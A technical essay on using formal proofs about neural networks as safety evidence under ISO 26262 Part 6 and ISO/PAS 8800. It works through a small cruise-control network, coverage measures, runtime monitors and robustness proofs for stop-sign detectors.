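### Qualify, check or compare

For a controller with a few inputs and up to a few hundred neurons, checking the proofs looks like the best option. The evidence applies to the exact network and property in the safety case, and it remains valid if the verifier is updated. The team can use a fast tool during development and record a proof only for the final network. Elboher and colleagues do something similar, requesting a certificate only after an ordinary run has succeeded. The main risk is that the proof run takes too long, so it is worth trying one on an early version of the network.

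Running two verifiers is easier to set up and works for larger networks, but the tools have to be independent. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are probably a better pair, since they come from different teams and use different bounding methods. Neither would detect a wrongly negated requirement in the query.

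In the 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples for the 50 queries, whereas PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property that α,β-CROWN marked as proved therefore has a reported counterexample. None of the three tools lost points, which suggests that the counterexample only just fails to break the limit. A team that used only α,β-CROWN would have recorded a proof for that property. If it had also run PyRAT or Vibecheck, it would have noticed the conflict and could have checked whether the limit left enough margin.

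Qualifying the verifier makes most sense for a supplier that will use the same version on many projects. In Embedded Computing Design, GrammaTech describes tool qualification as beyond the scope of most embedded software projects and recommends buying tools that an independent agency has already qualified. GrammaTech sells such tools, but its point about effort seems fair. A validation suite for a verifier would have to cover every layer type, number format and splitting method that the projects use, and the team would have to rerun it after each update. A qualified verifier could still make a mistake on a network unlike those in the suite, so it would be sensible to check the proof as well for the results that matter most.

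## Meeting the software requirements of ISO 26262 Part 6

An assessor who accepts the proof that the small cruise control never commands more than 2.5 m/s² must still decide which requirements of ISO 26262 Part 6 it helps meet, because most of the methods listed there are meant for programs written by people.

### How the method tables work

Each method has a rating for each ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation either way. As ISO explains at the start of Part 6, entries numbered 1, 2, 3 all apply, and a team that replaces one has to justify the replacement. Entries numbered 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives, from which the team chooses an appropriate combination. It can include methods that aren't in the table, and a single method can be enough. The team should prefer the higher-rated methods and has to explain why its choice meets the requirement.

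The methods for verifying a software unit are all alternatives. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook for the company's SCADE modelling tools, reproduces the 2018 ratings:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Pair programming | + | + | + | + |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
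| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Control flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Data flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analyses based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
| Resource usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ |
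| Back-to-back test of model and code | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Synopsys, another tool vendor, prints the same ratings.

ISO 26262 Part 6 rates formal verification no higher than "+" (recommended) at any ASIL. It rates semi-formal verification "++" (highly recommended) at ASIL C and D, although semi-formal verification usually gives weaker evidence. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reports that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, highly recommends formal methods for systems with high integrity levels. The lower rating for cars probably reflects how hard the methods were to use rather than doubts about proofs.

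### Where a network proof fits in the table

The footnote to the entry for abstract interpretation gives examples of faults in program code, such as data-type problems, uninitialised variables, race conditions, deadlocks and misused pointers. Astrée looks for faults of this kind. Zonotope and DeepPoly analyses use the same theory to bound a network's output, so a team that lists a DeepPoly run under this entry would be claiming credit for checks it has not made.

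Formal verification fits better. The example in Ansys is also a cruise control, and the property is that the throttle must equal the accelerator position whenever the cruise control is not on. An engineer draws the property as an extra block, connects it to the controller model and runs a tool that either proves the property or returns a sequence of inputs that violates it. This is very close to the query for y ≤ 2.5.

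Unlike neural networks, SCADE models are written in a formally defined language. TrustInSoft, which sells code analysers, interprets the standard as using "formal" only for notations with fully defined syntax and semantics, and "semi-formal" for methods that work on code. ONNX files have no formal semantics, so a strict assessor might call the network proof semi-formal. The less formal label would raise the proof's rating at ASIL C from "+" to "++". The label should matter less than the team's justification for the method, since the team can use unlisted methods anyway. The justification has to state which requirement the proof covers and over which inputs.

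### Does a proof make up for inspection?

The unit verification clause lists what all these methods together should show. A proof of y ≤ 2.5 contributes to some of it:

| What the team has to show | Contribution of the proof |
|---|---|
| The unit design meets the software requirements | Strong for the limit, none for requirements without a property |
| The source code matches the unit design | None without the rounding argument and back-to-back tests |
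| The implementation fits the hardware-software interface | None |
| There is no unintended functionality | Excludes demands above the limit, but not unwanted demands below it |
| Processor time and memory are sufficient | None |
| The safety measures are in place | Only for measures inside the verified network |

Inspection is most useful for finding unintended functionality. The small network's sums are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2. A reviewer who reads them may notice that changing the sign of x2 swaps the two sums and leaves y the same. The controller therefore reacts identically to a vehicle pulling away at 20 m/s and to one that the car is approaching at 20 m/s. The proof of the limit does not reveal this serious defect, but a reviewer can find it by inspection without having suspected it.

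In a network with 300 neurons, nobody would spot such a symmetry in the weights. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2018), which draws on workshops with Swedish automotive experts, concludes that source code reviews do not apply to deep networks. A proof is therefore often the only available substitute for a review. For the stated requirement, the proof is better than any inspection, because a reviewer can overlook a violation. Other requirements are covered only if somebody has turned them into properties to check. For example, the monotonicity check described earlier would find the defect in the response to x2, but only if an engineer thought to run it.

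Reviewers can still read the properties, the scaling code and the training data records, and they can plot the controller's output. If the controller has two inputs, one plot shows its entire behaviour and makes the symmetry obvious, but with five inputs a plot shows only a slice.

### Testing the 26% figure

The figure of 26% for verification, mentioned at the start, comes from Salay and Czarnecki. They took the 83 software methods in the 2011 edition and calculated a score for each ASIL a:

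S(a) = sum of C(m) × R(m, a) / sum of R(m, a).

R is 2 for a highly recommended method, 1 for a recommended one and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if method m still applies under the condition in question and 0 if it doesn't. They calculated separate scores for verification and testing and averaged them over the four ASILs, which differed little:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
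| Specification available, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The table has no row for a component with both problems, such as a typical pedestrian detector.

The 26% probably includes no credit for formal verification, because Salay and Czarnecki say that interpreting its results requires an understanding of the implementation. That concern seems overstated when the requirement is a limit on the output. If a verifier returns x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and a demand of 3, anyone can see what is wrong without knowing what each neuron does.

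Full credit for a proof would still hardly change the score. In the 2018 table, the nine methods from walk-through to abstract interpretation are worth 13 points in total at ASIL C. Inspection is worth 2 and formal verification 1, so an inspection would add about 15 percentage points and a proof about 8. At ASIL A and B, a proof would add nothing. The score measures how much of the table a team can use, and a proof of every safety requirement would earn the same single point as a proof of one. The low score doesn't show whether a proof is enough, though it is a good reason to look for other evidence.

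The 97% score for testing is too high for a neural network. Judging by the category names, 26 of the 83 methods are tests, worth at most 52 points in total. Going by the 2018 ratings, the three measures of code coverage for software units are worth at least 4 points at every ASIL. Excluding them would remove at least 7.7% of the points, so the 97% must include them. Salay and Czarnecki calculated this score for uninterpretable software in general, and they say that code coverage does not apply directly to machine learning.

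### Coding rules and tests

Part 6 also has rules for writing code, such as limited use of pointers and no recursion, both highly recommended at ASIL C. The C code for a network can follow them easily because it consists of loops over arrays. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which the rules don't cover. For example, low complexity is highly recommended at every ASIL, but a common measure of it counts the independent paths through the code, so a loop over neurons gets the same value regardless of the number of neurons.

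ISO 26262 highly recommends requirements-based tests at every ASIL. AbsInt, the company behind Astrée, argues for doing static verification first and then concentrating testing on the properties it has not settled. AbsInt has a commercial interest in this order, but it also makes sense for the cruise control, where the team can spend most of its tests on the scaling code, the timing and the behaviour on the target processor. The team still needs some tests of the limit, because tests run the real program.

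The verifier's analysis can help engineers choose these tests. Part 6 highly recommends equivalence classes and boundary values for ASIL B and above. An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the software should treat alike, so one test can represent them all. The signs of z1 and z2 divide the small network's input box into four such classes, and the output follows a single linear formula in each. Good boundary values are the corners of the box, points on the lines x2 = x1 and x2 = -x1 where z1 or z2 changes sign, and inputs just outside the box, which check the clipping.

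Fault injection tests the program with deliberately corrupted values. A single bit flip in memory can change a single-precision weight from 1.0 to infinity. The proof doesn't cover this because it assumes the original weights. A checksum on the weights can catch the error, and fault injection tests whether it does.

Back-to-back tests seem applicable to neural networks, at least those exported to C, although Salay and Czarnecki consider them inapplicable to machine learning. The tests need a model that can simulate the software unit, and the trained network is such a model. Ansys tells SCADE users that they can skip the tests because independent assessors have qualified its code generator. A team whose export tools lack such a qualification should still run them.

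### Full coverage from one input

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. At ASIL C, the standard highly recommends branch coverage, which requires the tests to produce both outcomes of every decision. It also recommends, but less strongly, statement coverage and MC/DC, a stricter measure that requires the tests to show that each condition independently affects its decision.

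The core of the cruise control in C could look like this:

```
y = 0;
for (i = 0; i < N; i++) {
    z = W[i][0]*x1 + W[i][1]*x2 + b[i];
    if (z > 0) y += z;
}
```

With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = -0.5, z is 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. A single run takes both branches of the "if", and the loop starts and ends. This one input gives 100% statement and branch coverage, and also full MC/DC because each decision has only one condition.

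The altered network, with the third neuron that pushes the demand to 3, uses the same code with N = 3 and a longer table of weights. The same input still covers all of the code and gives an output of 1, so the test passes even though the controller breaks its safety requirement.

Researchers have proposed measures that fit networks better. One is neuron coverage, the share of neurons active in at least one test. In the altered network, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, -0.5) never activate the third neuron, so coverage is only two thirds, which is a useful warning. But adding the input (0.6, 0.6), where the output is 1.4, raises coverage to 100% without revealing the violation.

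A complete proof covers every combination of active and inactive neurons that inputs in the region can produce. For the output limit, it therefore serves the purpose of coverage, which is to show that the tests have not missed an important part of the program. The team should still measure code coverage, since a line that no test has run may indicate dead code or a missing test. The safety case should state that the coverage figure reflects only the loops, and cite the proof as evidence for the weights.

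### Tracing requirements to weights

The safety case also has to link each software requirement to its implementation, which in ordinary code can be a function or a few lines. In a network, a requirement such as y ≤ 2.5 depends on all the weights together, so the link has to point to the whole network. A usable record would contain the requirement's number, the query file, the network file, the verifier's version and settings, the result with any certificate, and the program built from the network. Checksums show whether any of the files has since changed.

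Tracing neurons back to requirements works less well. A reviewer can ask which requirement any line of code serves, and a line that serves none is suspicious, but neurons rarely have a single purpose. The small network's second neuron makes the car accelerate towards a slower vehicle at x1 = 0, x2 = -1. It also supplies half the demand at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where the car should close a large gap, so deleting it would remove the defect but also halve that demand.

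### Treating the weights as configuration data

Carmakers are used to configuring software with separate data. For example, the same engine control program can run in several car models, each with its own calibration tables. Annex C of Part 6 sets requirements for software configured this way. A team could therefore develop the loop above as ordinary code and treat the network's weights as configuration data.

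Treating a neural network's weights as calibration data describes the program accurately and puts the weights under version control, with their own checks. It doesn't reduce the ASIL, because a wrong weight can cause the same unwanted acceleration as a wrong line of code. Unlike most calibration values, such as a maximum torque, a single weight has no meaning that an engineer could use to judge which values are reasonable.

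A verifier can sometimes supply the missing range. If each of the four hidden weights, which are 1 or -1, can vary by 10% in size, the largest demand occurs at x1 = x2 = 1, where z1 = 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2, z2 = 1.1 - 0.9 = 0.2 and y = 2.4. The limit of 2.5 therefore holds for every set of weights in these ranges. If the two output weights can also vary by 10%, the maximum rises to 2.64 and the proof fails. In a deep network, such variations build up from layer to layer, so the permitted ranges would probably be too narrow to be useful.

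### Keeping the network behind a monitor

Salay and Czarnecki propose a new rule for the start of a project. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they should implement it with conventional code instead of machine learning. The limit of 2.5 m/s² is such a requirement, so under this rule the network can still choose the acceleration, but separate code should enforce the limit.

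ISO 26262 allows this through ASIL decomposition (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*), which divides a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. An ASIL C requirement can become ASIL C for a monitor, which must then meet the requirement on its own, and QM for the network, which needs only ordinary quality management. Borg and colleagues likewise recommend surrounding a network with a "safety cage".

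For the cruise control, the monitor can be very short:

```
if (!(y >= 0.0f && y <= 2.5f)) {
    y = 0.0f;
    disengage();
}
```

If a corrupted weight is infinite and the program multiplies it by zero, the result is "not a number". The version above rejects this value, but the more natural test, "if y is greater than 2.5", would let it through because every comparison with it is false.

The altered network outputs more than 2.5 m/s² in about 1.2% of the input box, where the gap is at least 15 m too long and the vehicle ahead is at least 10 m/s faster. The monitor enforces the limit in these situations, but it switches off the cruise control each time. For the original network, the proof of y ≤ 2 shows that the monitor never intervenes as long as the program runs correctly. With a monitor in place, the safety argument for the limit no longer depends on this proof, which instead serves as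 evidence that the cruise control will stay available.

The monitor blocks only the outputs it checks for. At x1 = 0 and x2 = -1, the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards a slower vehicle, and the code above does not block it. A second rule could forbid acceleration whenever x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ -0.5. This rule needs the distance and speed measurements, so if it uses the same faulty radar signal as the network, both fail. A monitor for a pedestrian detector is even harder to build, because it needs a separate way to detect that something is in the road.

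The network must also not disturb the monitor. AbsInt explains that all the embedded software takes on the highest ASIL unless its components meet criteria for coexistence, which include freedom from interference. If the network's code writes past the end of an array, it could overwrite the monitor's data. If it runs too long, the monitor may run too late. Abstract interpretation of the C code can prove that it never writes past the end of an array, so the entry in the method table applies here as its footnote describes.

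### Repeating the proof after retraining

After each retraining, the team has to run the verifier again, recalculate the rounding margin and repeat the tests on the target. Much of this can run automatically. ISO mentions continuous integration as a way to keep the results consistent. In continuous integration, a build system compiles and tests the software after every change, and it can also run the verifier.

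Running time is harder to plan for. A retrained network of the same size may have more unstable neurons, so a proof that used to take a minute may time out. A sensible precaution is to keep the last verified version ready for release until the new one has passed.

If a team keeps retraining a network until it passes a fixed set of tests, the tests gradually lose their value, because the team has in effect fitted the network to them. A correct proof doesn't have this problem, because it covers the whole input region however many attempts failed before it. But each attempt is another chance for a bug in the verifier to produce a false proof, so checking a proof certificate for the final version becomes more important.

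All this assumes that the weights stay fixed once the car is on the road. Zhang and Li point out that a network that continues to learn during operation needs verification at run time. The safety argument for such a network would have to rely on the runtime monitor.

### What the third edition may change

According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the plans for machine learning at the start of the revision included tailoring Part 6 to machine learning, extending Annex C to cover its configuration, adding guidelines for training data and aligning the standard with ISO/PAS 8800. The planned extension of Annex C suggests that the new version may explicitly support treating weights as configuration data. However, these plans are almost three years old, and the drafts may no longer follow them.

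In March 2026, the comment periods closed on second working drafts of several parts of the revised ISO 26262, including the vocabulary in Part 1. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as confidence in software tools, as well as Part 5 on hardware and the general guidelines in Part 10. The ballots run until early January 2027. Part 8 is now a Draft International Standard, a full text on which national standards bodies vote.

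Part 6 matters most for neural networks, but the stage of its revision is less clear. ISO began the revision in October 2024, and DIN's project page still lists it as a working draft, though that entry may be out of date. UL expected the new edition in 2027, but Omnex more recently forecast the second quarter of 2028.

The 2018 text applies until the new edition is published. ISO confirmed *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) in 2024 and now marks it "to be revised". The catalogue entry for the draft of Part 8 exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears, so a project that starts now could probably finish under the 2018 rules. The entry also states that the document does not address nominal performance. Part 6 of the 2018 edition contains the same short sentence, although ISO dropped a longer version that named adaptive cruise control. If the final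 text keeps the short sentence, a network that works as designed but performs poorly will still fall under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

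## Using a worst-case proof where the requirement is a failure rate

The small cruise control must never demand more than 2.5 m/s², and a proof over the whole input box can show that it meets this requirement. Perception requirements are usually rates, because no camera network finds every stop sign and the requirement has to set how many it may miss over a given distance. The number it actually misses depends on how often the car meets each kind of sign, weather and light, and a proof over a region doesn't include that information.

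The altered cruise control with the third neuron breaks the limit in about 1.2% of the input box, but it could break it for a very different share of driving time. One driver might encounter the dangerous combination of a long gap and a much faster vehicle ahead once a month and another several times an hour, so the same network would have a much higher failure rate in the second driver's car.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of verification

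ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, allows both kinds of evidence. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates its requirements. Verification must show that the AI system meets its safety requirements and give confidence that it has no unintended functionality. Testing is compulsory for components that can run on their own and for the integrated system. Engineers must derive the test cases with methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as equivalence classes and boundary values, and give each case a pass or fail criterion. A proof can therefore support the tests but not replace them. The contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has several headings on testing and one on quantitative targets, but none on formal verification.

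Proofs are better suited to another of the demands. If the AI system meets a requirement only in part of its input space, the team has to report this to the engineers of the surrounding system. This report is easy to write because a verifier's result always comes with the exact region of inputs it covers.

### From missed stop signs to a detection score

Hawkins wrote the guide for BSI, the British standards body, and uses a road-sign detector as the example. The analysis starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs a car passes in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing one. The car sees each sign in many video frames, so the system architect also has to decide how many frames with a detection the car needs before it must brake. Hawkins arrives at three requirements for the network:

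- It detects stop signs in the correct location in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 30 frames a second, the 1% error rate in the second requirement allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so later software has to filter the detections.

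How safe a 95% detection rate is also depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose each stop sign is in view for 100 frames, and 5% of signs are so faded that the network never detects them, while it detects the others in every frame. The network meets the requirement but misses one sign in 20 completely. If the misses were instead spread independently over all frames, the network would almost never miss a sign completely.

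Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single score, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. A detector attaches a confidence value to each box it draws around a sign, and a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one sufficiently. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more real signs but also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off as a number between 0 and 1, and mAP is its mean over the classes of sign.

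An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. A detector that finds 90% of the stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has that score but misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows. Hawkins acknowledges that the team has to justify the threshold against all three requirements, but the example does not include this calculation.

The score must also hold across a range of conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high, and glare has four settings. Ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs have three settings each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may not occur in practice. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type, which is fewer than one image per combination. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images. This requirement is partly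 a worst-case one, because a good average in clear weather cannot make up for a poor one in fog.

### What DeepCert proved and what it only tested

For fog, Hawkins relies on a method called DeepCert, which "provides test and formal verification evidence". According to the guide, the selected network, "Model 3b", keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe what the method does. It mixes each pixel x with a uniform fog colour C:

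x' = (1 - ε)x + εC.

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the fog colour is left. For each image, DeepCert searches for the lowest ε at which the network gives a wrong answer. In test mode, it tries a haze level and halves the search range after each attempt. In formal mode, it uses Marabou to check whether any level from 0 to a given limit causes an error.

Paterson and colleagues ran the formal mode on only four of their twelve networks, and only for haze:

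| Networks | Accuracy without haze | Evidence on haze |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B (speed signs, small) | 82%, 85% | tests, and proofs for 30 images |
| 2A, 2B (speed signs, larger) | 87%, 87% | tests |
| 3A, 3B (speed signs, convolutional) | 99%, 98% | tests |
| 4A, 4B (CIFAR-10 photographs, small) | 49%, 47% | tests, and proofs for 30 images |
| 5A, 5B (CIFAR-10, larger) | 53%, 53% | tests |
| 6A, 6B (CIFAR-10, convolutional) | 84%, 85% | tests |

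None of the networks both has a proof and is accurate enough for a car. The 30 speed signs also all belong to one class and exclude any that the network misread in clear weather.

Network 3B classifies 32-by-32-pixel images by which of seven speed limits they show. It doesn't locate signs, its data contain no stop signs, and it is scored by accuracy rather than mAP. If it is Hawkins' "Model 3b", the figure of 0.9 is for a different task from the one in the requirement. But Hawkins describes the network in the example as a YOLO object detector, so it may be a different network with a similar name, in which case DeepCert's published proofs don't cover any similar network. Either way, the haze result in the guide should count as a test result unless someone produces the proofs.

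The distinction matters because the test and the proof can give different haze limits. They gave the same limit for all 30 speed signs, but for one CIFAR-10 photograph the test gave 0.365 and the proof gave 0.0723. The network misclassified the photograph at 0.0723, classified it correctly at 0.18, and misclassified it again at 0.365. A search that starts at 0.5 and then tries 0.25 skips the first group of errors.

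Paterson and colleagues also noticed that haze hardly affected the classification of one class of speed sign. Both convolutional networks assign a plain fog-coloured image to that class, so they give the right answer even when the sign is completely hidden. A proof of robustness up to ε = 1 would therefore be correct for many images in this class, but it would not be evidence that the network can detect the sign.

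### A hypothetical count of proved frames

Suppose a team offers local robustness as evidence for the 95% requirement. In this example, with invented numbers, the team samples 1,000 frames that contain a stop sign within 80 metres. For each frame, a verifier tries to prove that no pixel change up to some small ε alters the network's output. It succeeds on 970 frames and times out on the other 30.

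The 30 frames are undecided because a timeout is neither a proof nor a counterexample. Even a counterexample would show only that the network misreads some slightly changed version of a frame, and it may still read the recorded frame correctly.

A robust answer can also be wrong, as described earlier. Suppose the labels reveal that the network misses the sign in 20 of the 970 frames, perhaps because leaves cover part of it. Suppose also that the network is right in 25 of the 30 undecided frames. An exact binomial calculation then gives these lower bounds, each with 95% confidence:

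| What the team counts | Frames out of 1,000 | Share of all such frames, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust, whether right or wrong | 970 | 95.9% |
| Proved robust and right | 950 | 93.7% |
| Right in an ordinary test | 975 | 96.5% |

The first row passes the 95% mark, but the requirement is about the quantity in the third row, which can be measured without a verifier. The proofs also show that 950 of the right answers would stay correct under small disturbances such as sensor noise. They don't cover the next frame of the same video, in which the sign is larger and has moved, because that frame differs from this one by far more than ε.

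All three bounds assume that the frames are an independent random sample of the driving the car will do, which video frames rarely are. Frames recorded only on sunny roads can't support a bound for driving in fog, however many there are. Frames of the same sign are also not independent. If the team recorded ten frames of each of 100 signs, and the 30 undecided frames all show the same three signs, the sample is closer to 97 successes out of 100, and the first bound drops from 95.9% to 92.4%.

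### Weighting regions by use

A better way to get from proofs to a rate is to divide the input space into cells and weight each one by how often the car is in it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine estimates of each cell's robustness with the operational profile, which describes how likely each kind of input is in use. In essence, the probability of a wrong answer is the sum over all cells of

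(share of inputs in the cell) × (share of the cell where the answer is wrong).

Proving the requirement for a cell makes the second factor exactly zero there. In the altered cruise control, a verifier can prove the limit everywhere except in the corner where x1 is above 0.75 and x2 is above 0.5, which is 3.1% of the box. If recorded trips show that the car spends 0.2% of its cruise-control time in this corner, the demand exceeds the limit for at most 0.2% of that time. That would be unacceptable for the acceleration limit, which must always hold, but a similar bound could show that a required detection rate is met.

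The weight of each situation is still a statistical estimate of how often it occurs, and recordings contain the least data about rare situations. If a situation occurs in none of 1,000 independent trips, it could still occur in up to 0.3% of all trips, at 95% confidence. The weights also change when the carmaker sells the car in another country or allows it on other roads.

The number of cells is the larger obstacle for cameras. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image gives about 10^925 cells. Zhao and colleagues tested a prototype tool on simplified case studies, using estimates for the cells rather than proofs. For road scenes, a team would have to divide a few physical quantities, such as distance and fog density, into cells and use an image generator to relate those quantities to pixels.

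When a network has few inputs, proofs can cover its whole input space. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes such a method from the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace. The method divides the input space into regions and uses abstract interpretation to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each. Where a proof fails, engineers generate new data and split the region further. If every region passes, the threshold holds for all inputs, so it no longer matters how often inputs fall in each region. The method suits networks that approximate a known function, because measuring the error requires a reference value. A network that detects pedestrians has no such function.

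### Bounding the probability itself

Probabilistic verification assumes a distribution for the inputs and bounds the probability of a violation. One version uses branch and bound to split the input space into boxes. The verifier adds up the probability of the boxes it has proved safe, does the same for boxes where every point is a violation, and keeps splitting the rest.

If every point in the altered cruise control's input box is equally likely, the corner has a probability of 3.1%. Everything outside the corner is safe. Inside it, the cruise control violates the limit at every point where both inputs are above 0.875, and this smaller square has a probability of 0.4%. The probability of a violation therefore lies between 0.4% and 3.1%. Further splits narrow the range towards the true value of 1.2%.

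These bounds are as rigorous as an ordinary proof, but only for the assumed distribution, and no real car meets all gaps and speeds equally often. The choice of distribution therefore needs its own evidence, just as the weights of the cells do. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the complexity of probabilistic branch and bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It also mentions methods that estimate the probability of a violation by adaptive sampling, which is faster but gives less certainty.

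A purely statistical guarantee can be enough when the requirement is a rate. Kaulen and colleagues describe a mode of the verifier NNV that uses conformal prediction, a technique that turns results on sampled inputs into bounds that hold with a chosen probability for new ones. This mode scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's exact analysis. A probabilistic guarantee is a weakness in a competition for proofs, but it may be all the team needs if a requirement must hold on 95% of frames, provided that the sampled frames resemble those the vehicle will encounter on the road.

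### Checking inputs while the car is driving

Another approach is to check each input during the drive and use the network's output only if the input lies in a region covered by a proof. How often inputs fall outside that region then affects availability rather than safety.

The verified region should match the inputs that occur in operation. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, points out that counterexamples outside the operational design domain are irrelevant to certification. Engineers commonly take the smallest and largest recorded value of each input and verify the resulting box. This treats the inputs as independent, but sensor readings are often strongly correlated. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the recorded data instead, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. Current verifiers can handle such shapes directly.

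For the altered cruise control, this could reverse the result. If x1 + x2 never exceeded 1.5 in the recordings, the region would lose its dangerous corner, and the largest possible demand would be exactly 2.5. The network that failed over the box would now pass. But nothing prevents a car from meeting x1 = x2 = 1 one day, so the proof needs a line of code to go with it:

```
if (!(x1 + x2 <= 1.5f)) disengage();
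```

With this check, and some margin for rounding, the limit no longer depends on the recordings. If they were unrepresentative, the cruise control would switch off more often than planned.

Such a check is impractical for a camera because local robustness proofs cover small regions around stored images, and a new frame would have to fall inside one of them. For the six speed signs that Paterson and colleagues list, changes of 0.002 to 0.010 per pixel were enough to produce an error. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step of an 8-bit camera is about 0.004. All 3,072 values would then have to match a stored image almost exactly, so the network would almost never be allowed to act.

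Engineers can instead monitor for "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists such monitors as one of several tools for aviation, and ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has annex entries on out-of-distribution data and on monitoring the environment. However, such a monitor has its own error rate, and an ordinary-looking image can still lie outside every region covered by a proof.

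A haze sensor would be a more limited solution. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a car able to measure haze could switch between networks, since one may be better in clear air and another in thick fog. The car could also stop relying on the camera when haze exceeds the level the team has verified. This check is easy to program because it involves a single number. The car would then rely on the camera only within the verified haze range, but the scene would still be new.

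### How much weight local robustness deserves

People who build verifiers tend to regard formal proofs as necessary for safety. Kaulen and colleagues, many of whom develop such tools, call guarantees on a network's behaviour "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications. Cofer, at Collins Aerospace, would allow machine learning even at aviation's highest criticality level if the network is simple and takes a small number of well-defined numerical inputs with fixed ranges, "not images". Formal methods could help to justify that such a network has no unintended behaviour. Cofer expects complex networks to fall short of these objectives for now.

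Paterson and colleagues doubt that small pixel changes tell engineers much about the road. Blur, haze and changing light alter an image far more than the usual robustness proofs allow for. Their measurements show that the two kinds of robustness can even point in opposite directions:

| Speed sign | Smallest harmful pixel change (1A / 1B) | Smallest harmful haze level (1A / 1B) |
|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 0.002 / 0.006 | 0.623 / 0.525 |
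| No. 52 | 0.006 / 0.010 | 0.830 / 0.654 |
| No. 114 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.451 / 0.225 |
| No. 47 | 0.006 / 0.006 | 0.592 / 0.752 |

For signs 4 and 52, network 1B tolerates larger pixel changes but less haze than network 1A. For sign 114, the two networks are equally robust by the pixel measure, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. These are selected results from two weak networks, so they show that the pixel measure can be misleading, but not how often.

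Defenders of formal proofs can reply that this is an argument for choosing better properties. DeepCert itself uses a verifier to prove robustness to haze. Paterson and colleagues also accept that small changes sometimes matter, for example when someone attacks a network or when its inputs are physical quantities such as an aircraft's speed and course.

The critics still have a good objection, because a proof of robustness to haze covers only one stored scene. For a detection rate, proving local robustness therefore adds little to a large, independent test. It is much stronger evidence for a requirement on sensor noise, which concerns the small region around each image. For a controller with a few physical inputs, a proof can cover the whole region of use, so the objection does not apply.

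### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 and ForMuLA accept

An assessor can refer to two documents from 2023. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is an international standard on using formal methods for neural networks in any industry. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) is a report by Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

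| | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | ForMuLA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | How to select, apply and manage formal methods | How formal methods can help meet EASA's objectives for machine learning |
| What the methods can assess | Stability, sensitivity, relevance, reachability | Stability, robustness, intended behaviour |
| Role of statistics | Can demonstrate robustness but not prove it | Supports the formal methods, for example in checking data quality |
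| Main limits | Scalability, and local proofs that do not extend to other samples | Scalability, especially for models with many inputs |

In the ISO/IEC standard, stability means that the output stays the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity is how much the output varies. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. Reachability concerns the states an AI system can enter in its environment.

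ISO/IEC recommends a stability criterion for any network that makes decisions, such as a classifier. The criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. It must hold throughout the stated domain, not just on a set of examples. The domain is a set of possible inputs without their frequencies, and the result is a single yes or no for the whole set. A team could use the standard to document each of the 970 proofs in the example above, but it would still need the sampling argument to derive a share of frames from them.

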